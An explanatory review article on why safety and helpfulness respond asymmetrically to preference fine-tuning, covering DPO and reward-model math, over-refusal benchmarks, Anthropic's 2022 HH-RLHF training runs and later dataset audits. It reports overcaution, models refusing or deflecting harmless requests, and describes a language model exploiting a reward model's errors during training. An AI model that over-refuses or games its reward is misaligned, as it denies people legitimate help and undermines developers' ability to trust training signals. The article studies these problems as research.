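# Why safety and helpfulness respond asymmetrically to preference fine-tuning

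## How models are trained and tested for helpfulness and harmlessness

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. It is a large part of how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. They usually use it to train for both helpfulness, which means giving useful, accurate and complete responses to requests, and harmlessness, which means not giving harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon.

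Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to respond differently to the same kind of training. Models learn to refuse early in training, after little data, and the refusals appear mostly in the first words of a reply, while helpfulness keeps improving as training continues. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from how models learn and how much comes from the data and the tests.

### Tokens, base models and preference pairs

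A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A base model has learned only to predict the next token. When asked how to boil an egg, it may answer, or it may continue with three more cooking questions, because lists of questions are also common in text.

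Developers typically fine-tune the base model on example conversations and then use preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered separate pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness for the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Researchers still use these pairs widely. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads a month in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026).

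### Training through a reward model

One way to use the pairs is to train a second model to predict them. This reward model is a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number, the score $r(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

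$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a coin toss and a margin of 3 to about 95% confidence in the preferred response. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the dataset $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

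Only differences between scores for the same prompt enter this loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best language model that one can train on them. A score of 2 for refusing to explain bomb-making and a score of 2 for a good answer about taxes are therefore not measured from the same zero, so a chart with a "harmlessness reward" above a "helpfulness reward" does not show that the model is better at harmlessness. Changes in scores over time on a fixed set of prompts are still meaningful.

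Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

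Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. At a single position in the text it is

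$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}$$

with the sum running over every possible next token $v$. Suppose the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 as the first token and "Sorry" 0.1. If training swaps the two figures, the divergence at that position is about 1.76. If training evens them out at 0.5 each, it is about 0.51, and if nothing has changed it is zero. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of these per-token values, which means that one can ask where in a response the training has changed the model.

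### Training on the pairs directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose exact solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

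$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the score of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. With the model in training in place of the ideal one, what remains of each score is

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

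Putting these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

The language model now serves as its own reward model. Its implicit score $s_\theta$ for a response is $\beta$ times how much training has raised that response's log-probability, and the margin is again the difference between two scores. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a large enough change at a few positions can produce the whole margin.

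In theory, both routes lead to the same best model under mild assumptions. This does not show which behaviours a model learns first during training, or whether the order is the same for both routes.

### Why a learned pair stops teaching

Both losses have the form $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The slope with respect to $m$ is $-(1 - \sigma(m))$, so each pair's gradient is scaled by $1 - \sigma(m)$, the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering.

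| Margin | Probability given to the right ordering | Weight of the pair, 1 − σ(margin) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

At margin 5, a pair has about one seventy-fifth of the weight in training that it had at margin 0. The model has already learned the pair, so further training on it changes the model very little. This weighting is useful, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without it.

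This could affect the two goals differently. If nearly every harmlessness pair sets a refusal against a response that complies, a single shift towards refusing raises the margins of all these pairs together, and they soon contribute little to further training. Helpfulness pairs vary more. One rejected response has a wrong date, another skips a step, and a third is long-winded, so fixing one of these problems does little to raise the margins of the other pairs.

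If one rater in four disagrees with the majority, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.1, where the gradients from the two sets of labels cancel. Each comparison still produces a gradient on its own, however long training lasts.

But the weight cannot be the full explanation. At the start of DPO, the model and its frozen copy are normally identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight of 0.5. Any early lead for harmlessness has to come from the other factor in the update, how strongly a change in the model's parameters moves the margin. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) ties that factor to distinguishability, meaning how far apart preferred and rejected examples lie in the model's internal representation. In the reward-model route, the weight affects only the training of the reward model. The language model is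 then trained on the reward model's scores, which may have a ceiling of their own.

### Harmlessness tests count failures

A refusal is a response that declines the request, often with a stock opening such as "I cannot". The basic test of harmlessness is to send a model harmful requests and count how often it responds with harmful content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 instead reports the harmless response rate, the percentage of responses without harmful content, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model scored 94.67% on its own and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where it runs with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation).

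A model can pass a harmlessness test without refusing. Anthropic counts any response that does not facilitate the harm as a pass, including one that redirects the user. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a move away from training refusals and towards "safe-completions", a method based on the safety of the output. A study that reports only a refusal rate has therefore not measured harmlessness, or vice versa.

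A model that refused everything would get a perfect harmlessness score, so testers also check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. Reward models can also learn to favor refusals with little regard to the request. When Tanwar and Atanasova trained small reward models on harmlessness pairs alone, the models picked the right response 98.67% of the time when the prompt called for a refusal, but only 5.76% of the time when a similar-looking prompt should have been answered.

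Those look-alike prompts come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first dedicated test of over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use words with a second, violent meaning, as in killing a Python process. Others ask about weapons in Minecraft, historical atrocities, or the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 unsafe prompts serve as contrasts, and each differs from a safe one by a small edit.

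The annotators sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where the model declines and then answers anyway. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. The model was not retrained between the two tests, so refusal scores don't reflect preference fine-tuning alone.

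XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts. They had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests and turn each one into five safe prompts that resembled it, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged harmless. OR-Bench contains 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, plus 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. About 1,000 of the safe prompts form a hard subset, chosen because several leading models had refused them, so refusal rates on this subset are a poor guide to ordinary use.

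Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. The models were finished products from different companies and differed in much besides their safety training. Newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors. In 2026, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own benign prompts and measured an over-refusal rate of 0%, and 0.34% with the system prompt.

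All these tests reduce a response to yes or no. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which uses filtered versions of both benchmarks, labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, then merges the two kinds of refusal into one rate. Such a rate discards much of the information in the responses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Yet the model that best separated risky from benign prompts ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models also tended to hedge and then partly help, which a yes/no count cannot capture.

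### Helpfulness tests compare responses

Helpfulness has no comparable list of failures to count. Accuracy tests cover questions with a known answer, but for most requests testers ask which of two responses is better. They ask either a person or a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares responses. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. Bai and colleagues also converted such preferences into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Another common measure is the average score from a reward model.

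Measures of helpfulness are open-ended, unlike counts of harmful responses. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, but testers can switch to a stronger opponent when a model gets close, and Elo and reward scores have no fixed maximum. A response passes a harmlessness test if it avoids harm, whereas a helpful response could nearly always be clearer or more complete.

The scale used to report results can by itself produce an apparent asymmetry. If a model's log-odds of refusing harmful requests rise by 2 at each stage of training, from −2 to 6, and its helpfulness score also rises by 2 each time, both improve evenly. But the refusal rate goes 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%, 99.8%, so on a chart harmlessness rises sharply and then levels off while helpfulness climbs steadily. The scale can also make a large improvement look small. Anthropic's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures by a factor of eleven, from 5.33%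 to 0.47%, which is a gain of less than five percentage points in the harmless response rate.

### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that safety is easier to train than helpfulness may mean any of the following.

- Models learn harmlessness faster. They need fewer pairs or fewer training steps to get most of the improvement they will ever get. Testing this takes learning curves on comparable scales.
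- Models learn harmlessness more shallowly. The training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, or later training undoes it more easily. These are two different properties, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other.
- Harmlessness reaches a ceiling sooner. Scores come so close to their maximum that further improvement can neither show up nor earn a reward. The ceiling may belong to the test: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built harder safety tests from cases its models were still getting wrong, because the older ones had become relatively saturated.
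- Harmlessness is only measured differently. Models improve on both goals in much the same way, and yes/no counts, lenient thresholds or judges with a taste for refusals create the contrast.

None of these claims implies the others. A model could learn to refuse within a few hundred steps and still do so robustly and throughout the response, or it could learn slowly and end up with a change that a little further training removes. Even if the measurement explained the learning curves, it would not show which part of the response the change affects. The following sections take the claims in turn, beginning with Anthropic's 2022 training runs.

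## The first evidence, from Anthropic's 2022 training runs

Anthropic first encountered the asymmetry as a practical problem. Early in the work they published in April 2022, Bai and colleagues noticed that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. The models would advise a user who voiced any displeasure to seek therapy. The team concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly blamed how they had collected their data.

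### The two datasets

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one to continue from. For the helpfulness dataset, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness dataset, they red-teamed the model, meaning they deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

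Picking the worse of two responses also identifies the better one, so the label loses no information. The problem is that red-teaming conversations continue from the worse response, whereas helpfulness conversations continue from the better one. After a few turns of red-teaming, the assistant may already have complied with the request several times, and both new responses tend to comply too, so the pair contains a bad response and a slightly less bad one. A reward model can learn from such pairs which responses to score lower, but its training data almost never includes an excellent response to a harmful request.

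Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully explore the models' weaknesses, but they advised others not to copy it for training. The alternative, asking workers to provoke harm but pick the least harmful response, had confused some of them in early versions.

The datasets also differed in size and in which models wrote the responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
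|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned to imitate a prompted assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model, showing the best of several responses (usually 16) as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

So about 63% of the helpfulness comparisons contain responses from improved systems, against less than 5% of the harmlessness comparisons.

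### Where the scores ended up

To diagnose the problem, Bai and colleagues looked at how a 52-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses in the comparison data, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained a language model of the same size against that reward model and periodically scored its responses to held-out helpfulness and red-teaming prompts. Because scores for different prompts have no common zero, the trained model's scores are best compared with those of the human-labelled data for the same goal. The model's average score on helpfulness prompts stayed within the range of the comparison data, but its average on red-teaming prompts was higher than the scores of nearly all the responses the workers had compared.

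Bai and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation on harmlessness and probable under-optimisation on helpfulness. The reward model has few examples in the upper tail, so a higher score there may no longer reflect what people prefer. In a separate experiment that supports this part of the interpretation, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a language model against one and checked it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the language model was exploiting its errors. The penalty for drifting from the starting point did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001, so even a KL divergence of 100 would have reduced the reward by only 0.1 points.

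They also suggested why harmlessness had run ahead. A response like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and giving it at the right moment "just requires learning to classify harmful requests". They therefore expected harmlessness to be easier to learn than helpfulness. The paper did not test this by comparing how many steps or examples each goal needed. Its chart shows only where the scores ended up relative to the data.

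Another experiment in the same paper gives the expectation some support. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on language models' activations to tell red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts. Using the helpfulness training set and just ten red-teaming examples, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the largest model's activations, meaning that a randomly chosen red-teaming prompt got a higher "harmful" score than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt 94% of the time. Even with a 13-million-parameter model, it reached 0.86. Before any harmlessness training, the activations evidently already held the information needed to sort these prompts. But the two sets of prompts differ in subject as well as intent, so the result is only weak evidence that the activations distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

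If refusing is the least harmful thing a model can do, more data of the same kind won't help much, because a refusal is hard to improve on. Bai and colleagues thought it would be better for the model to explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator", but their data did little to teach this behavior. They planned to collect new data in which workers would pick the best response. In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem.

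That change seems to have held back harmlessness. Bai and colleagues tracked how often their final model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. On the harmlessness pairs, this figure did not seem to improve during training, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. This measure differs from the reward score, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, which goal improves appears to depend a good deal on which prompts the developers use.

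### Mixing the two goals

Bai and colleagues also tested how helpfulness and harmlessness interact in reward models. They fixed the training set at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%, for models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Reward models trained on one goal alone did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would rank half the pairs correctly, so one that does much worse must have learned something that makes it favour the more harmful response. Training on helpfulness pairs presumably makes it favour full, direct answers, which are often the harmful ones on red-teaming prompts. Training on harmlessness pairs has the opposite effect, which Tanwar and Atanasova still saw in 2026 when they trained small reward models on the same data. Models trained on either kind of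 pair fail on the other, which is good evidence that the goals conflict but no evidence that one is easier than the other.

The conflict shrank as the models grew. On mixed data, larger reward models did better on both goals and were less sensitive to the proportions. In a second test, Bai and colleagues kept all the data and multiplied the loss on the harmlessness pairs by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

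Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" suggests that a reward model may in effect first sort prompts into reasonable and harmful ones, then score the response based on that category. A larger model sorts prompts better, so it relies less on a single scoring rule for all of them.

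Average accuracy over the two goals was higher when harmlessness comparisons had a weight of 2 or 3 than when they had a weight of 1. The dataset had a little over twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so a weight of about 2.2 gives both goals the same total influence. The best weight is roughly what we would expect from this imbalance alone, with no sign that harmlessness needed much less emphasis to be learned.

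When workers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the models trained only for helpfulness to those trained for both helpfulness and safety. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to the missing "hostage negotiator" examples, but they expected some real tension to remain even with those examples, because caution would slightly reduce performance.

### Several causes at once

The red-teaming scores landed in the upper tail, and the models overreacted to sensitive topics. It is much less clear that harmlessness reached the upper tail because it is easier to learn than helpfulness, since the two goals differed in at least four ways.

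One possible explanation is the data used for comparison. Most of the harmlessness comparisons contain responses from the starting model, in conversations that workers had steered toward harmful responses. Suppose that training raises a model's score by 2 points on both kinds of prompt. Suppose also that all the harmlessness responses come from the starting model, while the helpfulness responses come half from the starting model and half from systems that are already 2 points better, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each group. The trained model's average score would then beat about 98% of the harmlessness responses but only 74% of the helpfulness responses, although it improved equally on both. The chart dates from an earlier stage of the project and may have used a different mix of data, so this explanation has not been demonstrated.

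The amount of data is harder to interpret. There were fewer harmlessness than helpfulness comparisons overall, so more data can't explain the lead. But a small dataset could produce a reward model that is easier to exploit, which would also push scores into the tail.

Bai and colleagues also changed the mix of prompts used during reinforcement learning, and the problem eased. This change is the closest thing in the paper to an intervention on a cause. But they don't report a series of runs that varied only the prompt mix, so the size of its effect is unknown.

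Finally, the tasks themselves differ, since one stock refusal fits many harmful requests. But how easy that makes harmlessness depends on the scoring rule. If the raters had marked down bare refusals and rewarded good explanations, harmlessness would have been a harder task. The 2022 paper doesn't include a clean test, which would need equal numbers of comparisons from the same models, conversations that always continue from the better response, and equal shares of prompts.

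### What later audits found in the data

Anthropic released the comparisons as HH-RLHF. In the most relevant outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmlessness data and sorted them by whether each was acceptable in itself, not just better than the alternative.

| Type of preferred response | Share |
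|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed to answer properly | 44.5% |
| Harmful: preferred only because the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

In one pair, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. In the preferred response, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. Other preferred responses are nonsense or repeat the question. These examples support Bai and colleagues' account of the data but suggest it is rather too mild, because even the less harmful response was seldom good.

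The audit is limited because the researchers labelled the responses themselves, mostly with one reader per response. When they labelled 400 responses a second time, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the overall shares hardly changed.

To see what models learn from this material, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older base models with DPO, once on the helpfulness data alone and once on the full dataset. They chose older models because these had no extensive safety training that could confound the results. On XSTest, the test of over-refusal described earlier, the models trained only on helpfulness refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. The models trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones.

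Many of these "refusals" had nothing to do with safety. Chehbouni and colleagues detected them by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and one model, asked how to terminate a contract, apologised and said it did not understand the question. These models had apparently learned to sound confused, as so many of the preferred responses do. Sounding confused is even easier to learn than classifying harmful requests, and it counts as harmlessness when harmlessness is measured by refusals. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may well distinguish the two kinds of prompt better.

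The researchers removed all pairs whose prompts mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", which made up about 4% of the pairs. Without these pairs, the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, and its refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 61% to 49%. One of the other two models also refused fewer safe prompts, while the third barely changed.

Refusals are rare in the dataset. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label all 160,800 training pairs for 19 features. In the 2024 preprint, refusals make up 4.8% of the preferred entries and 4.8% of the rejected ones. The harmlessness data make up about 26% of the pairs, so even if every preferred refusal were in that part, refusals would account for at most 18% of its preferred responses. Most harmlessness pairs therefore don't set a preferred refusal against a response that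 complies. A more likely explanation for Anthropic's models is that the few good refusals scored near the top of the range, and reinforcement learning led the models to repeat them everywhere.

Estimates of how many preferred responses are harmful depend on who labels them. GPT-4 Turbo rated 94% of all preferred responses harmless, which leaves about 9,300 harmful ones. The rate found by Chehbouni and colleagues implies about twice as many in the harmlessness data alone.

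Other audits looked for wrong labels. Bai and colleagues had already reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample. Revel and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the dataset still ranked 26% of the pairs differently from the human label. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model's rankings contradicted 25% of the labels, and reversing those labels made DPO work better, so many of them were probably wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used an automatic error detector, which flagged 39% of the HH-RLHF responses, against 1.4% in another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. But they treated each response as good or bad in isolation, so a harmful response that won against a worse one looks like an error even if the worker chose correctly. The 39% figure is therefore probably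 too high as an estimate of wrong choices.

These error rates cover the dataset as a whole and don't show whether one goal had noisier labels. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough comparison by goal. The team had GPT-4 judge each pair four times, removed pairs with split verdicts, toxic preferred responses or other defects, and tested ten existing reward models on the rest. Five were more accurate on the main harmlessness test set than on the corresponding helpfulness set, and five were less accurate. The models had different training histories, so this doesn't test learning speed, but harmlessness was not consistently the easier goal to judge.

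Papers that built on the dataset repeated few of these doubts. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing Bai and colleagues and found that half described the tradeoff as a consequence of making models safer, rather than as a possible result of poor data or oversimplified goals.

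## How quickly each preference is learned, and from how much data

Bai and colleagues expected harmlessness to be easier to learn than helpfulness, but they did not measure how quickly models learn either. Later researchers have worked out, at least for simple cases, what makes one preference quicker to learn than another. Others have trained models on increasing amounts of safety data and recorded how the models' scores change.

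### Why a model learns some preferences faster

Im and Li studied DPO in a setting simple enough for proofs. They gave Llama-2-7B a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The statements are grouped by persona, such as agreeableness. For each persona, the preferred answer is "Yes" for 500 statements and "No" for another 500. In the first experiments they trained only the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state (the numbers that represent the text so far) into a score for each possible next token.

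In this setting, distinguishability is the distance between two averages: the mean hidden state of the "Yes" statements, $\mu_+$, and that of the "No" statements, $\mu_-$. Theorem 4.1 limits how far the output layer $W$ can move in $t$ training steps. Written with the $\beta$ of the DPO loss and a learning rate $\eta$, the limit is

$$\|W(t) - W(0)\| \le 6\,\beta\,\eta\,t\,\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|$$

This holds with high probability as long as the hidden states are not too spread out. If the two groups lie twice as far apart, the output layer can move up to twice as far in the same number of steps. Im and Li tested this on five personas and found that the output layer moved faster and the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones. The order of the personas stayed the same when they trained all the model's parameters, and they found similar behaviour in Mistral-7B.

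An upper bound allows fast learning but does not guarantee it. Another theorem in the paper guarantees a minimum rate of improvement, also proportional to distinguishability, but only for a limited number of steps and only if the examples within each group cluster tightly.

When a model learns several behaviours at once, they share each update. Let $b_i$ be the difference between the two averages for behaviour $i$, and let $\bar b$ be the mean of all the $b_i$. At the first step every example has the same weight, so the update points along $\bar b$. Im and Li show that the average gain for behaviour $i$ is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$, and they call a rescaled version of this the priority level:

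$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

Here $b_*$ is the longest of the $b_i$. Suppose that refusal has $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and helpfulness has $b_2 = (0, 1)$. Then $\bar b = (2, 0.5)$, and the priority levels are 0.97 for refusal and 0.06 for helpfulness. Refusal is four times as distinguishable but gains sixteen times as much, because its larger $b$ both pulls the update toward refusal and increases how much refusal improves from a step in that direction. The first step would improve both equally if the data had sixteen helpfulness examples for every refusal example.

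The directions also matter. If $b_2 = (-0.5, 1)$, so that helpfulness points slightly against refusal, its priority level falls to about −0.05 and the first update makes helpfulness worse. In this case, the update would improve helpfulness only if the data had more than 1.6 helpfulness examples per refusal example.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which of the two cases is more realistic. It measured the angle between the update from a safety dataset and the update from a user's own training data. With harmless user data, the cosine was 0.02, so the two updates were almost perpendicular, as in the first example. When all the user data was harmful, the cosine fell to −0.16. This evidence is limited because the main user task was classifying the sentiment of sentences, which is far from general helpfulness, and because any two unrelated directions in a space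 with millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Applying the theory to safety is therefore an inference, and checking it would require measuring distinguishability on real safety and helpfulness data. Refusal resembles the task that Im and Li studied, because prompts fall into two groups, those to refuse and those to answer, and one stock response fits the whole first group. The classifier that Bai and colleagues trained on just ten red-teaming prompts suggests that the two groups lie far apart. Helpfulness fits the setting much less well. The better answer to a tax question and the better of two poems have no token in common, so it isn't obvious which two averages to compare. Im and Li also caution that their results may not carry over to methods other than DPO.

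### Why an early lead may not last

A pair loses weight in training as its margin grows, by the factor 1 − σ(margin), so the preference that a model learns first is also the first to stop contributing. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Take the perpendicular example above and suppose that all refusal pairs share one margin and all helpfulness pairs another. Each margin $m$ then grows at the rate

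$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)$$

with $k = 16$ for refusal and $k = 1$ for helpfulness. Starting from zero, the margin at time $t$ satisfies $m + e^m = 1 + kt$.

| Training time | Refusal: margin | Refusal: probability of right ordering | Helpfulness: margin | Helpfulness: probability of right ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 93% | 0.4 | 61% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 99.4% | 2.2 | 90% |
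| 100 | 7.4 | 99.9% | 4.6 | 99% |

The refusal margin initially grows sixteen times as fast as the helpfulness margin. By time 10 both margins grow at the same rate, because the refusal pairs have lost nearly all their weight. Refusal would therefore look far easier to learn if training stopped at time 1, but hardly any easier if it stopped at time 100.

In real training, helpfulness pairs probably pull in many different directions, each with a small $b$, which would stretch out their part of the curve. Im and Li trained for a single pass through the data and describe one or two passes as standard, so a developer could also easily stop training while refusal is still well ahead.

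Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in *DataRx* whether examples a model has already learned still teach it anything. They sorted harmful prompts by whether a model already refused them, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models they tried, training on prompts the model had been answering unsafely led to fewer successful attacks than training on prompts it already refused. The models were trained to imitate example responses, not on preference pairs, but the gradient of the imitation loss also shrinks as the target response becomes likely.

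### Models pick up the simplest cues first

A model can quickly learn to refuse without learning to recognise harm. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the speed of safety training to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple predictive features before complex ones. In typical safety data, the chat template (the fixed markers that surround a user's message) and sensitive words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability" are simple features that predict refusal well. The user's intent is much harder to work out, and a model can score well on the training data without doing so.

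Liu and colleagues tracked a reasoning model during reinforcement learning on safety data. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose sharply, and the model became much less safe when they removed the template, so it seems to have tied refusal to the template. From step 40 to step 100, the model depended less on the template, but over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the reward levelled off near its maximum of 1.0 and the training signal faded.

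The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the training signal faded once every response scored close to 1.0 and there was hardly any difference left to reinforce. For safety, this loss of signal is harmful because it sets in while the model is still refusing for the wrong reasons.

The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment that changed the training data. With ordinary safety training, a 7-billion-parameter model resisted 99.9% of harmful prompts but refused 74% of harmless ones, averaged over three over-refusal tests. Liu and colleagues then added harmless prompts that contained the same sensitive words, paired with helpful answers. The model still resisted 98.4% of harmful prompts, and over-refusal fell to 29%. Much of what the model learned from ordinary safety training must therefore have been to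 react to particular words.

The theoretical support is weaker. Liu and colleagues describe it as an intuition, backed by a heuristic analysis of a simplified model. Their argument also compares simple and complex cues within safety training, and it applies to helpfulness only if helpfulness lacks simple cues, which is doubtful. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos et al., 2025) lists a bias towards longer responses among DPO's known weaknesses, and length is a very simple cue. A model could raise its helpfulness score quickly by writing more, just as it can raise its safety score by reacting to the word "exploit".

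### How many safety examples it takes

The best-known result on data quantity comes from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2024), which added safety examples to ordinary instruction data. The safety dataset has about 2,500 examples. Most are safe responses to harmful instructions, and none are designed to prevent over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small amount of this data made models much safer, while more than 2,000 examples increased over-refusal.

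Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, plotted a more detailed curve using the same dataset. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus randomly selected safety examples. One model scored the harmfulness of the responses from 0 to 4, and another counted successful attacks on a separate benchmark.

| Safety examples added | Harm score | Successful attacks |
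|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 51% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 39% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14% |
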